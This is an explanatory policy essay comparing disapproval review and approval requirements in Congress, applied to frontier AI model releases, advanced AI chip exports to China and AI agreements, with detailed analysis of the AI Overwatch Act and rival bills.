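# Approval or Disapproval: How Congress Could Review High-Risk AI Deployments, Chip Exports and International Agreements

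## How legislative review works, and what happens when Congress does nothing

Under legislative review, Congress lets the president or an agency make a decision but keeps a chance to vote on it. Congress has written such reviews into its laws on arms sales, nuclear cooperation, trade, military base closures and many other subjects. Each of those laws has to settle what happens if Congress does not vote, which is a real possibility because most measures that members introduce die without a vote.

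Congress can review an executive decision in two ways. Under disapproval review, the decision takes effect after a waiting period unless Congress enacts a resolution against it. Under an approval requirement, the decision cannot take effect until Congress enacts a resolution or bill in its favour. If Congress does nothing, the decision therefore takes effect only under disapproval review.

Lawmakers and advocacy groups now want Congress to have a say over three kinds of decisions about artificial intelligence: the release of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), the export of advanced AI chips, and the making of international agreements on AI. They too must choose between requiring Congress to approve a decision and allowing it to disapprove one. Congress does not currently review any of these decisions case by case. The procedures it might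 use come from older laws and are easiest to understand there.

### From notice to resolution

Arms sales are a useful example because the law is detailed and the leading proposal on chip exports copies it. The Arms Export Control Act requires the president to notify the Speaker of the House and the two foreign affairs committees 30 calendar days before the government can conclude a large sale, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2024). A sale is large if it involves $14 million or more of major defence equipment, or $50 million or more of other defence articles and services. For NATO members and five other close partners, the wait is 15 days and the thresholds are higher. The review period continues during recesses, so a president who sends notice just before a long one can use up much of the period while members are away.

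The executive branch usually notifies the committees informally before it sends formal notice of a sale, a custom that dates to a 1976 Defense Department letter. Since 2012, the State Department has given this informal notice 20 to 40 days before the formal one. Members can then raise objections in private. If a member places a "hold" on the sale, the department will generally not send formal notice, though it legally could.

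Once formal notice arrives, a member who objects can introduce a resolution of disapproval. The type of resolution the law requires determines whether the president can veto it. A concurrent resolution is passed by both houses but does not go to the president and does not have the force of law. A joint resolution goes to the president, who can sign or veto it, and has the same force as a bill. When Congress first gave itself a review of arms sales, in 1974, it chose the concurrent resolution, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* (2024), so majorities in the two houses could stop a sale without the president's agreement. Congress switched to the joint resolution in 1986 because the Supreme Court had ruled in 1983 that legislative vetoes (powers to cancel an executive decision by a vote of one or both houses, without the president) were unconstitutional. Congress has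 made the same switch in several other laws, according to *Legislative Procedures Enacted in Law*, a chapter of the House of Representatives' rules manual.

The change of one word made a sale harder to stop. Congress receives notice of a sale only after the president has decided in favour of it, so opponents have to persuade him to sign a law against his own decision or win a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto.

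### Getting to a vote

A resolution can also fail before it reaches the president. A committee can decline to act on it, and the leaders of the majority party, who decide what comes to the floor, can leave it off the schedule. In the Senate, opponents can also filibuster, which means prolonging debate to prevent a vote. Ending the debate, a step called cloture, takes 60 of the 100 senators. Any one of these obstacles is enough to stop a resolution that has a 30-day deadline.

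Congress's remedy is the expedited procedure, a set of rules in the statute itself that limit committee delay, debate and amendment for one narrowly defined kind of resolution. (Some statutes go as far as to print the text of the resolution, with blanks for the country and the date.) The purpose, according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Fast-Track" or Expedited Procedures* (2003), is to make a vote possible, not to make any particular result likely. A complete set has five parts:

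- a deadline for the committee to report the resolution;
- a way to take it from the committee if the deadline passes, either automatically or by a motion that any supporter can make;
- priority on the floor, so that the leadership's schedule cannot keep it off;
- a ban on amendments and a cap on debate;
- quick action on an identical resolution from the other house.

If Congress leaves out any one of these, the resolution can die at that point.

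The arms sales law gives a single senator, but not a single representative, a way to bring a resolution of disapproval to the floor when the committee does not act. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee has 10 calendar days to report the resolution. After that, a senator who favours it can move to take it from the committee, with an hour's debate on the motion. The Senate can then spend at most 10 hours on the resolution, which prevents a filibuster. In the House, a resolution that the Foreign Affairs Committee reports gets priority on the floor, but the law has no provision for taking a resolution from the committee if it fails to report one.

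Such gaps can be deliberate. Two trade bills of the 1997–98 Congress gave complete fast-track treatment to bills that carry out trade agreements, including a final vote within 15 days of session after the committee reported the bill or lost control of it. The two bills also covered resolutions about the president's negotiating authority and about whether a given trade bill could use the fast track at all. For those resolutions, the drafters limited debate and banned amendments but included no discharge clause, so members had no way to get a resolution out of committee. The Congressional Research Service thinks it very likely that the committees did this on purpose, to keep a veto for themselves. Even when a bill "provides expedited procedures," a measure it covers may never get a vote if the bill lacks a discharge clause.

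Nor is the guarantee of a vote as firm as its place in a statute suggests. The Constitution lets each house set its own rules, and expedited procedures count as such rules even though Congress enacts them as law. The House can set them aside by adopting a resolution from its Rules Committee. The Senate can do so by unanimous consent. Courts will not enforce them. They also run out: the fast route stays open for a limited period, as the Congressional Research Service's *Expedited Procedures in the House* explains, and after that Congress can still pass a resolution, but only the slow way. (For arms sales, Congress can pass an ordinary law to block a transfer at any time until delivery.)

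### The arithmetic

Suppose that all 435 representatives and all 100 senators vote, and that the president wants the deal, whatever it is.

Under disapproval review, a deal goes ahead unless its opponents pass a joint resolution against it, which takes 218 votes in the House and 51 in the Senate. If the president vetoes the resolution, they need two-thirds of each house to override the veto, or 290 representatives and 67 senators. Because both houses must vote to override, the deal survives if either 146 representatives or 34 senators support it. Those 34 senators, about 6 percent of the 535 members of Congress, could save a deal that every other member opposed.

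Under an approval requirement, supporters of a deal must win the votes of 218 representatives and 51 senators, or 50 senators with the vice president breaking the tie. The president then signs the approval, so no veto is involved. Opponents can stop the deal with either 218 representatives or 51 senators, even if the other house unanimously favours it.

| | Disapproval review | Approval requirement |
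|---|---|---|
| Who must assemble a majority | Opponents of the deal | Supporters of the deal |
| Votes that stop the deal | 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate | 218 in the House or 51 in the Senate |
| Votes that save or carry the deal | 146 in the House or 34 in the Senate | 218 in the House and 51 in the Senate (50 with the vice president) |
| Effect of a filibuster by 41 senators | The deal goes ahead | The deal fails |
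| Effect if leaders never schedule a vote | The deal goes ahead | The deal fails |

A deal that 40 percent of each house supports (174 representatives and 40 senators) goes ahead under disapproval review but fails under an approval requirement. A deal with 30 percent support fails under both, provided that its opponents can get their votes in time. A deal with 55 percent support survives under both if the Senate has to vote. So if every member votes, the choice of default changes the outcome only for deals that between about a third and a half of Congress supports. That range is fairly wide, and contested foreign policy decisions often fall inside it.

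The filibuster widens the range of support in which the two kinds of review can produce different outcomes, almost entirely by raising the support a deal needs under an approval requirement. Where it applies, 41 senators can block either kind of resolution. Under disapproval review, this changes little for a president willing to use the veto. Opponents of the deal need 60 votes to end debate, but they would need 67 to override a veto anyway, so the filibuster mostly spares the president the embarrassment of issuing one. Under an approval requirement, the number of senators who can block the deal drops from 51 to 41, so a deal with 55 percent support could fail.

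Unless the law guarantees a vote, a committee chair, the Speaker or the Senate majority leader can stop a resolution of approval or disapproval by not scheduling it. Under disapproval review, this helps the president, but under an approval requirement it can block a deal that the president wants and that majorities of both houses would have approved. An approval requirement without an expedited procedure is therefore much harder to meet than the need for 218 House votes and 51 Senate votes suggests.

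These numbers assume full attendance and a president who vetoes the resolution. Full attendance is unusual, and because a veto override takes two-thirds of the members who vote, absences lower the numbers somewhat. Cloture on a resolution takes three-fifths of all sitting senators, so an absence has the same effect as a vote to continue debate. The assumption about the veto matters more. A new president who dislikes a predecessor's decision will readily sign a resolution against it, and simple majorities are then enough. Disapproval review is therefore a much weaker check on a president's own decisions than on those made by others.

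### Variations on the two defaults

Congress has also written lighter, heavier and mixed forms of review. The lightest requires only that the executive branch notify Congress and wait before acting, and it gives Congress no special route to a vote. The Commerce Department, for example, must notify Congress before it issues certain export licences for semiautomatic firearms worth $4 million or more. Members can still object, hold hearings or try to pass an ordinary law.

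Approval with a guaranteed vote still requires Congress to approve a proposal, but committees and leaders can no longer kill it by ignoring it. The House of Representatives manual describes a law on reorganizing federal agencies that worked this way until the president's authority under it lapsed at the end of 1984. After the president sent Congress a plan, a committee chair in each house had to ensure that an approval resolution was introduced by the next day of session. The committee lost control of the resolution after 75 days, and any member could then call it up. Debate was limited to 10 hours, and a final vote had to follow immediately. If either house did not act within 90 days, the law treated this as "the same as disapproval of the resolution". These day counts excluded long adjournments, unlike the count for arms sales. Excluding them makes sense because a clock that runs through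 a recess helps whichever side benefits when Congress does not act.

A third design lets the president act first but requires Congress's approval to continue past a deadline. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, the president must withdraw forces from hostilities within 60 days of the required report to Congress, unless Congress declares war, authorizes the operation or extends the period. If Congress does nothing, the operation can therefore continue only until the deadline, though the president can take up to 30 more days if the safety of the troops during the withdrawal requires it.

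Finally, a law can include a waiver that lets the president skip the wait in an emergency. If the waiver is easy to invoke, the review constrains him much less. The 1974 arms sales review had a waiver from the beginning. Congress could not block a sale if the president certified in his notice that an emergency required it for national security. In recent years, presidents have used the waiver for sales to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Ukraine and Israel.

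### Who decides about AI today

A company that wants to ship a controlled AI chip to a restricted buyer or country needs an export licence, which the Commerce Department grants or refuses without asking Congress. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) reported that in December 2025 the Trump administration was moving to approve licences for Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, to sell its H200 processor to China. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded with the AI Overwatch Act, a bill that would put such licences under disapproval review.

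Who decides whether a frontier model is released is less clear than it was at the start of 2026. Formally, the developer does. In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, President Trump set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. He added that nothing in that part of the order authorizes a mandatory licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic, a leading developer, that it needed an export licence before it could give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic said that it could not shut out only foreigners at short notice, so it turned the models off for everyone. The law firm Mayer Brown,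 in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), called this use of export controls unprecedented and pointed out that the department had long held that remote access to software is not an export. The Washington Examiner reported that the department lifted the controls after Anthropic added safeguards.

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to, and a wider release followed in July after the administration agreed. A White House official nevertheless told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of CNBC's report. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, rejects that description,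 and the events of June make it hard to accept. But there are no public rules to check it against. The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but had still not published it by mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). It is probably fairest to say that developers decide on releases, the executive branch can press them very hard, and Congress has given neither a procedure to follow.

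The president decides whether to negotiate an international agreement on AI and, to a large extent, what form it takes. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. An executive agreement, which is any international agreement the president makes without that consent, may need no vote. Congress has created review procedures for some kinds of agreement, including those on nuclear cooperation, trade, and foreign governments' access to data held by American companies. The House manual lists review laws under 39 headings, none of them for AI. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that when Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in September 2026, Senate Democrats used a news conference to press Trump over his dealings with Xi.

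## The case for disapproval review: the AI Overwatch Act and chip exports

Supporters of disapproval review want Congress to hear about risky decisions before they take effect and have a chance to stop them, while ordinary business goes ahead without a vote. Their main proposal for AI is Brian Mast's AI Overwatch Act of December 2025. Mast said in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025) that Congress should oversee sales of advanced AI chips to adversaries "just as it does with arms sales".

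The bill's outside supporters make much the same case. FDD Action, the lobbying affiliate of the hawkish think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, argues in *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) that Congress would only be extending a process it has used for arms since 1976. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for pairing oversight with faster exports to trusted allies.

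The comparison with arms sales fits the AI Overwatch Act's review procedure better than it fits the exports under review. Arms sales go mostly to friendly governments, and Congress reviews only the large ones. The chip bill applies review only to exports to adversaries, with no minimum value and no emergency waiver. It makes exporting to other countries easier.

### Which chips and which buyers

Mast's original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), requires an export licence for any covered chip going to a buyer from a "country of concern". These countries are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. Later versions no longer name Venezuela and let the secretary of state add other countries from an existing export control list.

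The rule covers any buyer that is located or headquartered in one of these countries, or whose ultimate parent company is. A Chinese company therefore cannot avoid the rule by having a Malaysian subsidiary place the order. The original bill did not address Chinese companies that rent computing time on someone else's chips abroad.

The bill defines covered chips partly by existing export control categories and partly by performance. It covers chips with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more, a score that combines the number of operations a chip can do per second with the length of the numbers it works on. It also covers slower chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area or move data very quickly (1,400 gigabytes per second to and from memory, for example). Data speed matters because a chip with modest processing power can still be very useful for running AI models if its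 memory is fast. Bloomberg Government reported that the tests together cover Nvidia's H20 and anything more capable. The bill exempts chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres, such as gaming cards.

The Commerce Department could not issue a general licence, which covers a whole class of sales. Each sale would need its own application, so Congress would have a particular buyer and quantity to consider.

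### What Commerce must certify

At least 30 days before it approves a licence, the department must send the application to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee. The file has to include the number of chips, the final user and the licence conditions. It also has to include three certifications:

- that there are verifiable and enforceable ways to ensure that the user "has not, does not, and will not" support the military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities of a country of concern;
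- that the sale will not reduce the supply of such chips to American buyers;
- that it will not erode the American lead over that country in total installed computing power.

The department must attach its analysis for each, along with a technical assessment of how the sale affects American leadership in AI. If the director of national intelligence disagrees with that assessment, the committees can also receive the alternative view.

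An honest official might be unable to meet these requirements for any large sale to China. If a country's laws oblige companies to help its security services, the department must explain how the licence conditions deal with that. It must also certify that there are enough major components, such as high-bandwidth memory, to meet all American demand, which could rule out every sale during a shortage. The certifications might therefore stop more licences than Congress would, if officials take them seriously. The bill relies on the two committees to notice if officials do not.

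### The 30 days

The department must wait 30 days after the committees receive the certification. It can then issue the licence unless Congress has enacted a joint resolution against the sale within that time.

The original bill uses the Senate's expedited procedure for arms sales. As with arms sales, a House committee that opposes a resolution can block it by not sending it to the floor.

Congress has to enact the resolution within the 30 days, which include the time the president takes to sign or veto it. The Constitution gives him ten days, not counting Sundays. If he used all of them, both houses would have less than three weeks to pass the resolution and then override his veto. Congress could still pass a law against the sale later, but by then the chips might have shipped.

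### Old licences, the freeze and trusted operators

The bill treats existing trade much more harshly than future sales. It ends every current licence to export covered chips to covered buyers on the day it becomes law. The department must then refuse all new applications until 14 days after the administration sends Congress a strategy on adversaries' access to chips, including an assessment of China's own production.

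But the bill sets no deadline for the strategy, so an administration could write it quickly to resume sales or delay it to keep them paused.

In return, American companies with data centres abroad would get an exemption. If the department designates a company as a "trusted United States person", it can ship covered chips to countries that are not of concern without the usual licences, as long as it or a subsidiary owns and controls the chips once they are running. To qualify, a company must meet security standards and undergo annual audits or attest that it complies. It must keep at least half of its covered computing power in the United States, and investors from countries of concern can hold no more than 10 percent of the company. Of the bill's provisions, this exemption most directly lets ordinary business go ahead, and Mast and his allies present it as a benefit equal to the oversight.

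### From the committee vote to the defence bill

In January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee*. As part of a bipartisan agreement, the committee added a two-year ban on sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200. The bill had not yet been scheduled for a vote in the full House. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, had great influence over whether that vote would happen and had not taken a position.

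Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, introduced a Senate version on 30 April with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) shares the House bill's name and much of its wording but contains no resolution of disapproval. The department must certify, notify Congress and wait, and can then issue the licence. FDD Action (2026) described a 30-day notice to Congress when it endorsed the Senate bill, whereas its January endorsement of the House bill had described a power to block.

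Mast wanted Congress to oversee the administration's decisions, but Banks also wanted to write one of those decisions into law. A May statement from the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) lists first among the bill's benefits that it codifies President Trump's own prohibition on exporting the most capable chips.

In late June, Mast tried to add his act to the House version of the annual defence bill. His proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), keeps the joint resolution but drops the expedited procedure. Without a special route to a vote, the joint resolution gives members almost nothing beyond their ordinary power to pass a law, so the proposal's remaining value lies in the notice and the delay.

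Mast's amendment and the Senate bill lengthen the notice period from 30 to 60 days if the department sends the notice between 10 July and 7 September, when Congress takes its summer recess. However, a separate clause in the amendment still gives Congress only 30 days to enact the resolution. As drafted, the amendment would therefore delay the sale by another month without extending the formal deadline for stopping it.

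The Senate's route mattered more. In mid-July, senior senators put the act into a package of changes to the Senate's defence bill and cut the ban from two years to 18 months, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item that Senator Jim Banks's office reposted. Banks's own announcement, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), lists the ban, the certifications and the individual licences, but no power for Congress to block a licence. Rocco's response for Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, does not mention such a power either.

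Then the defence bill slowed down. Senate Democrats voted against opening debate on it because they objected to its cost and to the war with Iran. By mid-October, the full House had passed a defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared it with the Senate text, which was still the Armed Services Committee's version. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported that Nvidia and its rival AMD were meanwhile lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions.

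Support grew in November, after allegations involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said a consensus for limits was forming, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Later that month, *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) described documents showing that the administration had approved very large sales to Chinese companies.

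On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the act and two related bills in the defence package. He was the last lawmaker whose agreement was needed. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) lists three terms: a ban of at least 18 months on Blackwell-class chips, new limits on Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centres, and a 30-day window in which Congress can block licences for other advanced chips.

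| | House bill, December 2025 | Senate bill, April 2026 | Mast's amendment, June 2026 | Agreement, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on the most powerful chips | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, for at least 18 months |
| Wait after notice | 30 days | 30 days, or 60 in summer | 30 days, or 60 in summer | 30 days |
| Joint resolution of disapproval | Yes | No | Yes | Power to block reported, form unclear |
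| Expedited procedure | Yes, but weak in the House | No | No | Not reported |

So the 30-day review apparently survived the negotiations, but Faisal's account doesn't make clear how strong it is. A "window to block" could mean a resolution with a guaranteed vote, or only a month's notice in which members can try to pass an ordinary law. The act was also not yet law. The 8 December text of the defence package, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), still had a blank for the bill number.

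The defence authorization was a shrewd choice of vehicle because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, and a president who dislikes one part of it has to veto the whole bill. A president could veto a later resolution against a single chip licence without rejecting anything else.

### A ban above, review below

With the ban added, the act forbids sales of the most powerful chips outright and subjects sales of less powerful ones to review.

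The Senate bill and Mast's amendment set the main limit at a total processing performance of 21,000, which Blackwell chips exceed and the H200 does not. For chips first marketed after 1 January 2026, the limit is 4,800, so Nvidia could not get around the ban by designing a new chip that scores 20,000.

A sale above the line is harder than it would be under an approval requirement with a guaranteed vote, because the president would need a new law to permit it and Congress does not have to vote on one. A sale below the line can go ahead if Congress does not act.

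There is a reasonable case for splitting the chips this way. If most members already agree that no Chinese buyer should have a Blackwell chip, they gain nothing by reviewing each application. For an H200, whether to allow a sale may depend on who is buying, how many they want and what conditions apply, and a review gives Congress those facts. The split also suggests that the bill's supporters have limited trust in disapproval review, since for the chips that worried them most, they did not want to rely on a resolution that the president could veto.

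Neither the April bill nor the June amendment says when the ban would end. Both let the Commerce Department revise the performance limits, starting 24 months after the administration submits its strategy, if an interagency committee agrees by majority vote and the change does not harm national security. This may be what the press meant by a two-year ban, and it would fit with Faisal's "at least" 18 months in the December version. If so, the ban would stay in place until officials decided to loosen it.

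Both texts define the banned chips as a subset of the covered ones. If officials released a chip from the ban, it would therefore fall under the 30-day process. Congressional inaction, which had kept the chip out of China, would then allow its export there.

### Objections and replies

David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, opposed the bill in January, as did activists in Trump's political movement such as Laura Loomer. Their side's main economic argument is that strict controls take a market from American companies and give it to Chinese competitors. As Lawfare describes this position, controls have helped the Chinese chipmakers Huawei and Cambricon gain market share, while licensed sales bring in revenue for American companies and a 25 percent tariff for the Treasury. Some opponents add that the permitted chips are not the best ones and that selling them keeps China dependent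 on American technology. The administration acted on this view in January by moving H200 applications from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

FDD Action replies with estimates from Chris McGuire, a former US official. He estimated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best in early 2026, and expected them to be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. He also estimated that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator who supports the Senate bill, doubts that sales would keep China dependent for long. She expects Chinese companies to use American technology, copy it and then drive its makers out of business.

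If McGuire's numbers are roughly right, China could not soon replace what it would lose, which seriously weakens the lost-markets argument. But the numbers would support a complete ban, or a required vote on every sale, at least as well as they support disapproval review.

The commercial stakes have also shrunk since January. Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, Faisal reports, although it earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. The company's position has also become unclear. At a hearing on 3 December, Banks asked Huang, "now you're saying you're for it?" after reminding him that Nvidia had lobbied against Banks's earlier chip bill.

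Buyers would also face more uncertainty. A Chinese company planning a data centre would not know whether a new licence would survive the review, and the act would cancel any licence it already held. That gives it a reason to order from Huawei instead. Supporters can answer that case-by-case licensing already leaves these buyers uncertain, and that the exemption for trusted operators would give customers elsewhere more certainty. This is a fair reply about the 30-day wait but a weaker one about the freeze, which has no fixed end.

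The objection that caused the most anger was that the bill undermines the president. Warren Davidson, a Republican on the committee, told colleagues that "influencers at the behest of foreign governments and corporate lobbyists" had spread lies about the bill, which he said carried out Trump's own plan. Mast asked why members would not want to know "what the AI arms dealers want to sell".

Davidson's answer holds only as long as the president's policy stays the same. The flat ban would stop Trump from offering Blackwell chips to China as part of a wider deal, which is a large part of its purpose. The review constrains him much less. His officials must explain a sale and wait a month, and if Congress then votes against it, he can veto the resolution and let the sale go ahead.

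## The case for requiring a vote of approval

Four months before Mast introduced his bill, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, proposed the opposite default for chips. His bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act of 2025* (2025), would bar every sale of an advanced AI chip to China until Congress enacted a law approving it. The sponsors summarized the rule as "Either Congress says 'yes,' or it doesn't go at all," according to the South Asian Herald.

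Supporters of approval votes think that silence from Congress is little evidence of whether a decision is safe. A resolution of disapproval can fail to get a vote because a chairman ignored it or because Congress was in recess. For a small number of very dangerous decisions, supporters would rather wait for a vote than let the decision take effect without one. Congress already requires its approval for trade agreements and for nuclear agreements that fall short of the usual conditions, and the REINS Act, a Republican bill, would require it for major regulations.

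### One law for each shipment

Under Krishnamoorthi's bill, the Commerce Department would first review a proposed sale with the secretaries of defense, energy and state and the director of national intelligence. They would consider six factors:

- the effect on national security;
- the effect on American technological leadership;
- the risk of helping China's military;
- the risk of enabling human rights abuses;
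- whether China could get comparable chips elsewhere in comparable volume;
- the economic effect on American companies and workers.

The department could approve the sale only if it found, in coordination with the others, that the sale served American national security and foreign policy interests. Within 30 days of that finding, it would have to send Congress a report on the chip, the buyer, the intended use and the reasons for approval. The sale could then proceed only if Congress enacted a joint resolution "specifically approving" it.

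In July 2026, Forkast reported that the administration had cleared sales of Nvidia H200 chips to ZTE Kangxun Telecom and the server maker Maginfra, and sales of comparable AMD chips to a subsidiary of the software company Kingsoft. Under Krishnamoorthi's bill, Congress would have had to vote for each sale before the buyer could receive any chips.

The bill has three exceptions, for humanitarian exports, exports that American embassies and consulates in China need, and chips already lawfully in China that are going back for repair or replacement. It has no emergency waiver. The humanitarian exception could become a loophole, because the Commerce Department alone decides what qualifies and does not have to tell Congress.

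The bill's definition of an advanced chip is probably too broad. It includes any chip with either a total processing performance of 2,400, half the main threshold in Mast's bill, or a performance density (processing performance divided by chip area) of 1.6. A small chip can meet the density threshold without being powerful, and the bill does not exempt chips for phones or games. Read literally, the definition might require an act of Congress to ship some consumer electronics. The U.S. Senate's *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* (2025), a bipartisan bill, avoids this by requiring a chip to meet both thresholds and, like Mast's bill, by exempting chips not meant for data centres.

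But the definition of a buyer is narrow. It covers anyone in China, and companies elsewhere if the Chinese government or Communist Party owns, controls or directs them. A private Chinese company could probably still order chips through a Malaysian subsidiary, which Mast's bill would prevent.

The most serious gap is that the bill does not guarantee a vote. The leaders of either house, or 41 senators, could therefore stop a sale that most members of Congress supported.

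The whole act would also expire after three years. If Congress did nothing, the approval requirement would end and the decision would return to the Commerce Department. PolicySoup's *H.R. 5022 (119th) Bill Overview* showed the bill still in the House Foreign Affairs Committee in mid-2026, with only Democratic support.

### Moving arms sales to approval

Proposals to require a vote of approval long predate the dispute over chips. In 1986 Joe Biden, then a senator, proposed that Congress vote to approve "controversial" arms sales, which he defined by price and buyer. Senators Chris Murphy (a Democrat), Mike Lee (a Republican) and Bernie Sanders (an independent) revived his proposal in 2021 with the National Security Powers Act. Representatives James McGovern (a Democrat) and Peter Meijer (a Republican) introduced a similar bill that year. Both bills would also have required Congress to approve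 military operations and national emergencies. Scholars at the libertarian Cato Institute supported the Senate bill.

McGovern reintroduced his bill in 2023, this time with the Republican Nancy Mace. The U.S. House of Representatives' *National Security Reforms and Accountability Act* (2023) would require a joint resolution of approval before the government can sell, license, lease or lend certain weapons. The threshold is $1 million for firearms and ammunition, and $14 million for air-to-ground munitions, tanks and armoured vehicles, aircraft (including drones), and services and training.

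The bill may weaken Congress's position on sales of anything outside those categories, such as warships or air-defence missiles, because its "conforming amendments" appear to delete the existing disapproval procedure. Congress would still receive notice of a warship sale but would have no special way to stop it.

The bill exempts close partners, but the exemption is weaker than its supporters suggest. Lora Lumpe, who heads the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, wrote in *Arms Sales: The Case for Affirmative Congressional Approval* that the presumption of approval would stay in place for NATO allies and close defence partners. The 2023 text exempts NATO and its members, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Israel, New Zealand and Taiwan, but only if nobody introduces a resolution of approval within 15 days. A single member who opposed a sale to Israel could therefore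 introduce a resolution approving it, and the sale would then need a majority in both houses.

In an emergency, the president could skip the vote if he explained to the two foreign affairs committees how doing so would address the emergency. He would also have to certify that the weapons would arrive within 60 days, and he could not use the waiver for weapons made partly or wholly abroad. These conditions respond to real cases. Giroti (2025), in *Made in the U.S.A*, a note in the *Georgetown Law Journal*, points out that the 2019 emergency sales to Saudi Arabia and its neighbours included manufacturing agreements that would take years to produce anything. In February 2025 the State Department declared an emergency to sell Israel $675.7 million of munitions, with deliveries expected to begin in 2028. The 2023 bill would have ruled out the waiver in both cases. (Giroti also credits the House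 bill with a 30-day limit on emergencies, but that limit comes from its separate rules on national emergencies.)

The Senate would have to vote if supporters wanted it to. The Foreign Relations Committee would lose control of a resolution after 10 days of session. Senators could then spend at most four hours debating whether to take it up and at most ten debating the resolution itself, which they could not amend. The bill creates no such procedure in the House, so leaders there could block a sale.

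Giroti supports both bills and argues that they would restore a bargain Congress made in 1976, when it let the president approve arms sales on the understanding that majorities in the two houses could overrule him. The Supreme Court's 1983 decision stopped Congress from overruling him this way but left his power to approve sales in place. Giroti argues that Congress would have struck a different bargain if it had known this would happen.

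That is a good reason to change the law, but an approval requirement would give Congress more power than it had in 1976, when opponents needed majorities in both houses. Lumpe recounts that in 1981 the House voted overwhelmingly against selling radar planes and missiles to Saudi Arabia, but the sale went ahead because the Senate voted 52 to 48 against blocking it. Under an approval requirement, the House alone could have stopped that sale.

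### Why a ban is the strictest form

Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the SAFE Chips Act in December 2025. It would make the Commerce Department require a licence for advanced chips going to foreign adversaries and deny every application, rather than have Congress review the exports. Later that month, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, led 13 House Democrats in proposing a ban on selling the most advanced chips, including the H200, to China, according to *House Democrats Introduce Bill to Ban US AI Chip Sales to China* (Roy and Borter, 2025).

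A ban of this kind works like an approval requirement, because Congress can pass another law to permit a sale. Supporters of the sale need the same majorities as for a joint resolution of approval, but they get no help in reaching a vote. No official has to send Congress a proposal, and no committee has to consider one. Senators can filibuster the bill, and members of either house can try to attach unrelated amendments. Krishnamoorthi's bill is close to a ban in practice, since it adds only a review and a report.

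Congress has used bans before. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) cites the defence act for fiscal year 1999, which reclassified commercial satellites as defence articles and moved control over their export from the Commerce Department to the State Department. The paper also cites the ban on arms exports to state sponsors of terrorism, which the president can waive after notifying Congress and finding the export essential to national security.

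The Commerce Department cannot waive the SAFE Chips Act's ban for the first 30 months, so during that time the act is stricter than any approval requirement with a guaranteed vote. After that, the department could change the definition of an advanced chip to permit sales without a vote of Congress. It would need the support of a majority of an interagency committee and would have to brief two congressional committees 30 days beforehand.

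| | Krishnamoorthi's chip bill | House arms sales bill (2023) | SAFE Chips Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Congress must approve | Each sale of an advanced chip to China | Listed weapons sales above $1 million or $14 million | Any exception during the first 30 months |
| Guaranteed vote | No | In the Senate only | No |
| Emergency waiver | No | Yes, if delivery takes no more than 60 days | No |
| Later change without a vote | The act expires after three years | None | Officials can redefine the banned chips |

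### The argument from irreversible harm

The main argument for the stricter default is that some mistakes are permanent. Congress can approve a sale a month after wrongly holding it up, but it may never get back goods it wrongly lets through. Giroti notes that 360,000 of about a million small arms disappeared in Iraq between 2003 and 2008, even though thousands of American troops were in the country. Khawam cites a similar concern about chips from Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. They warn that buyers can redirect chips once they are inside China and that the most likely buyers have documented ties to its military.

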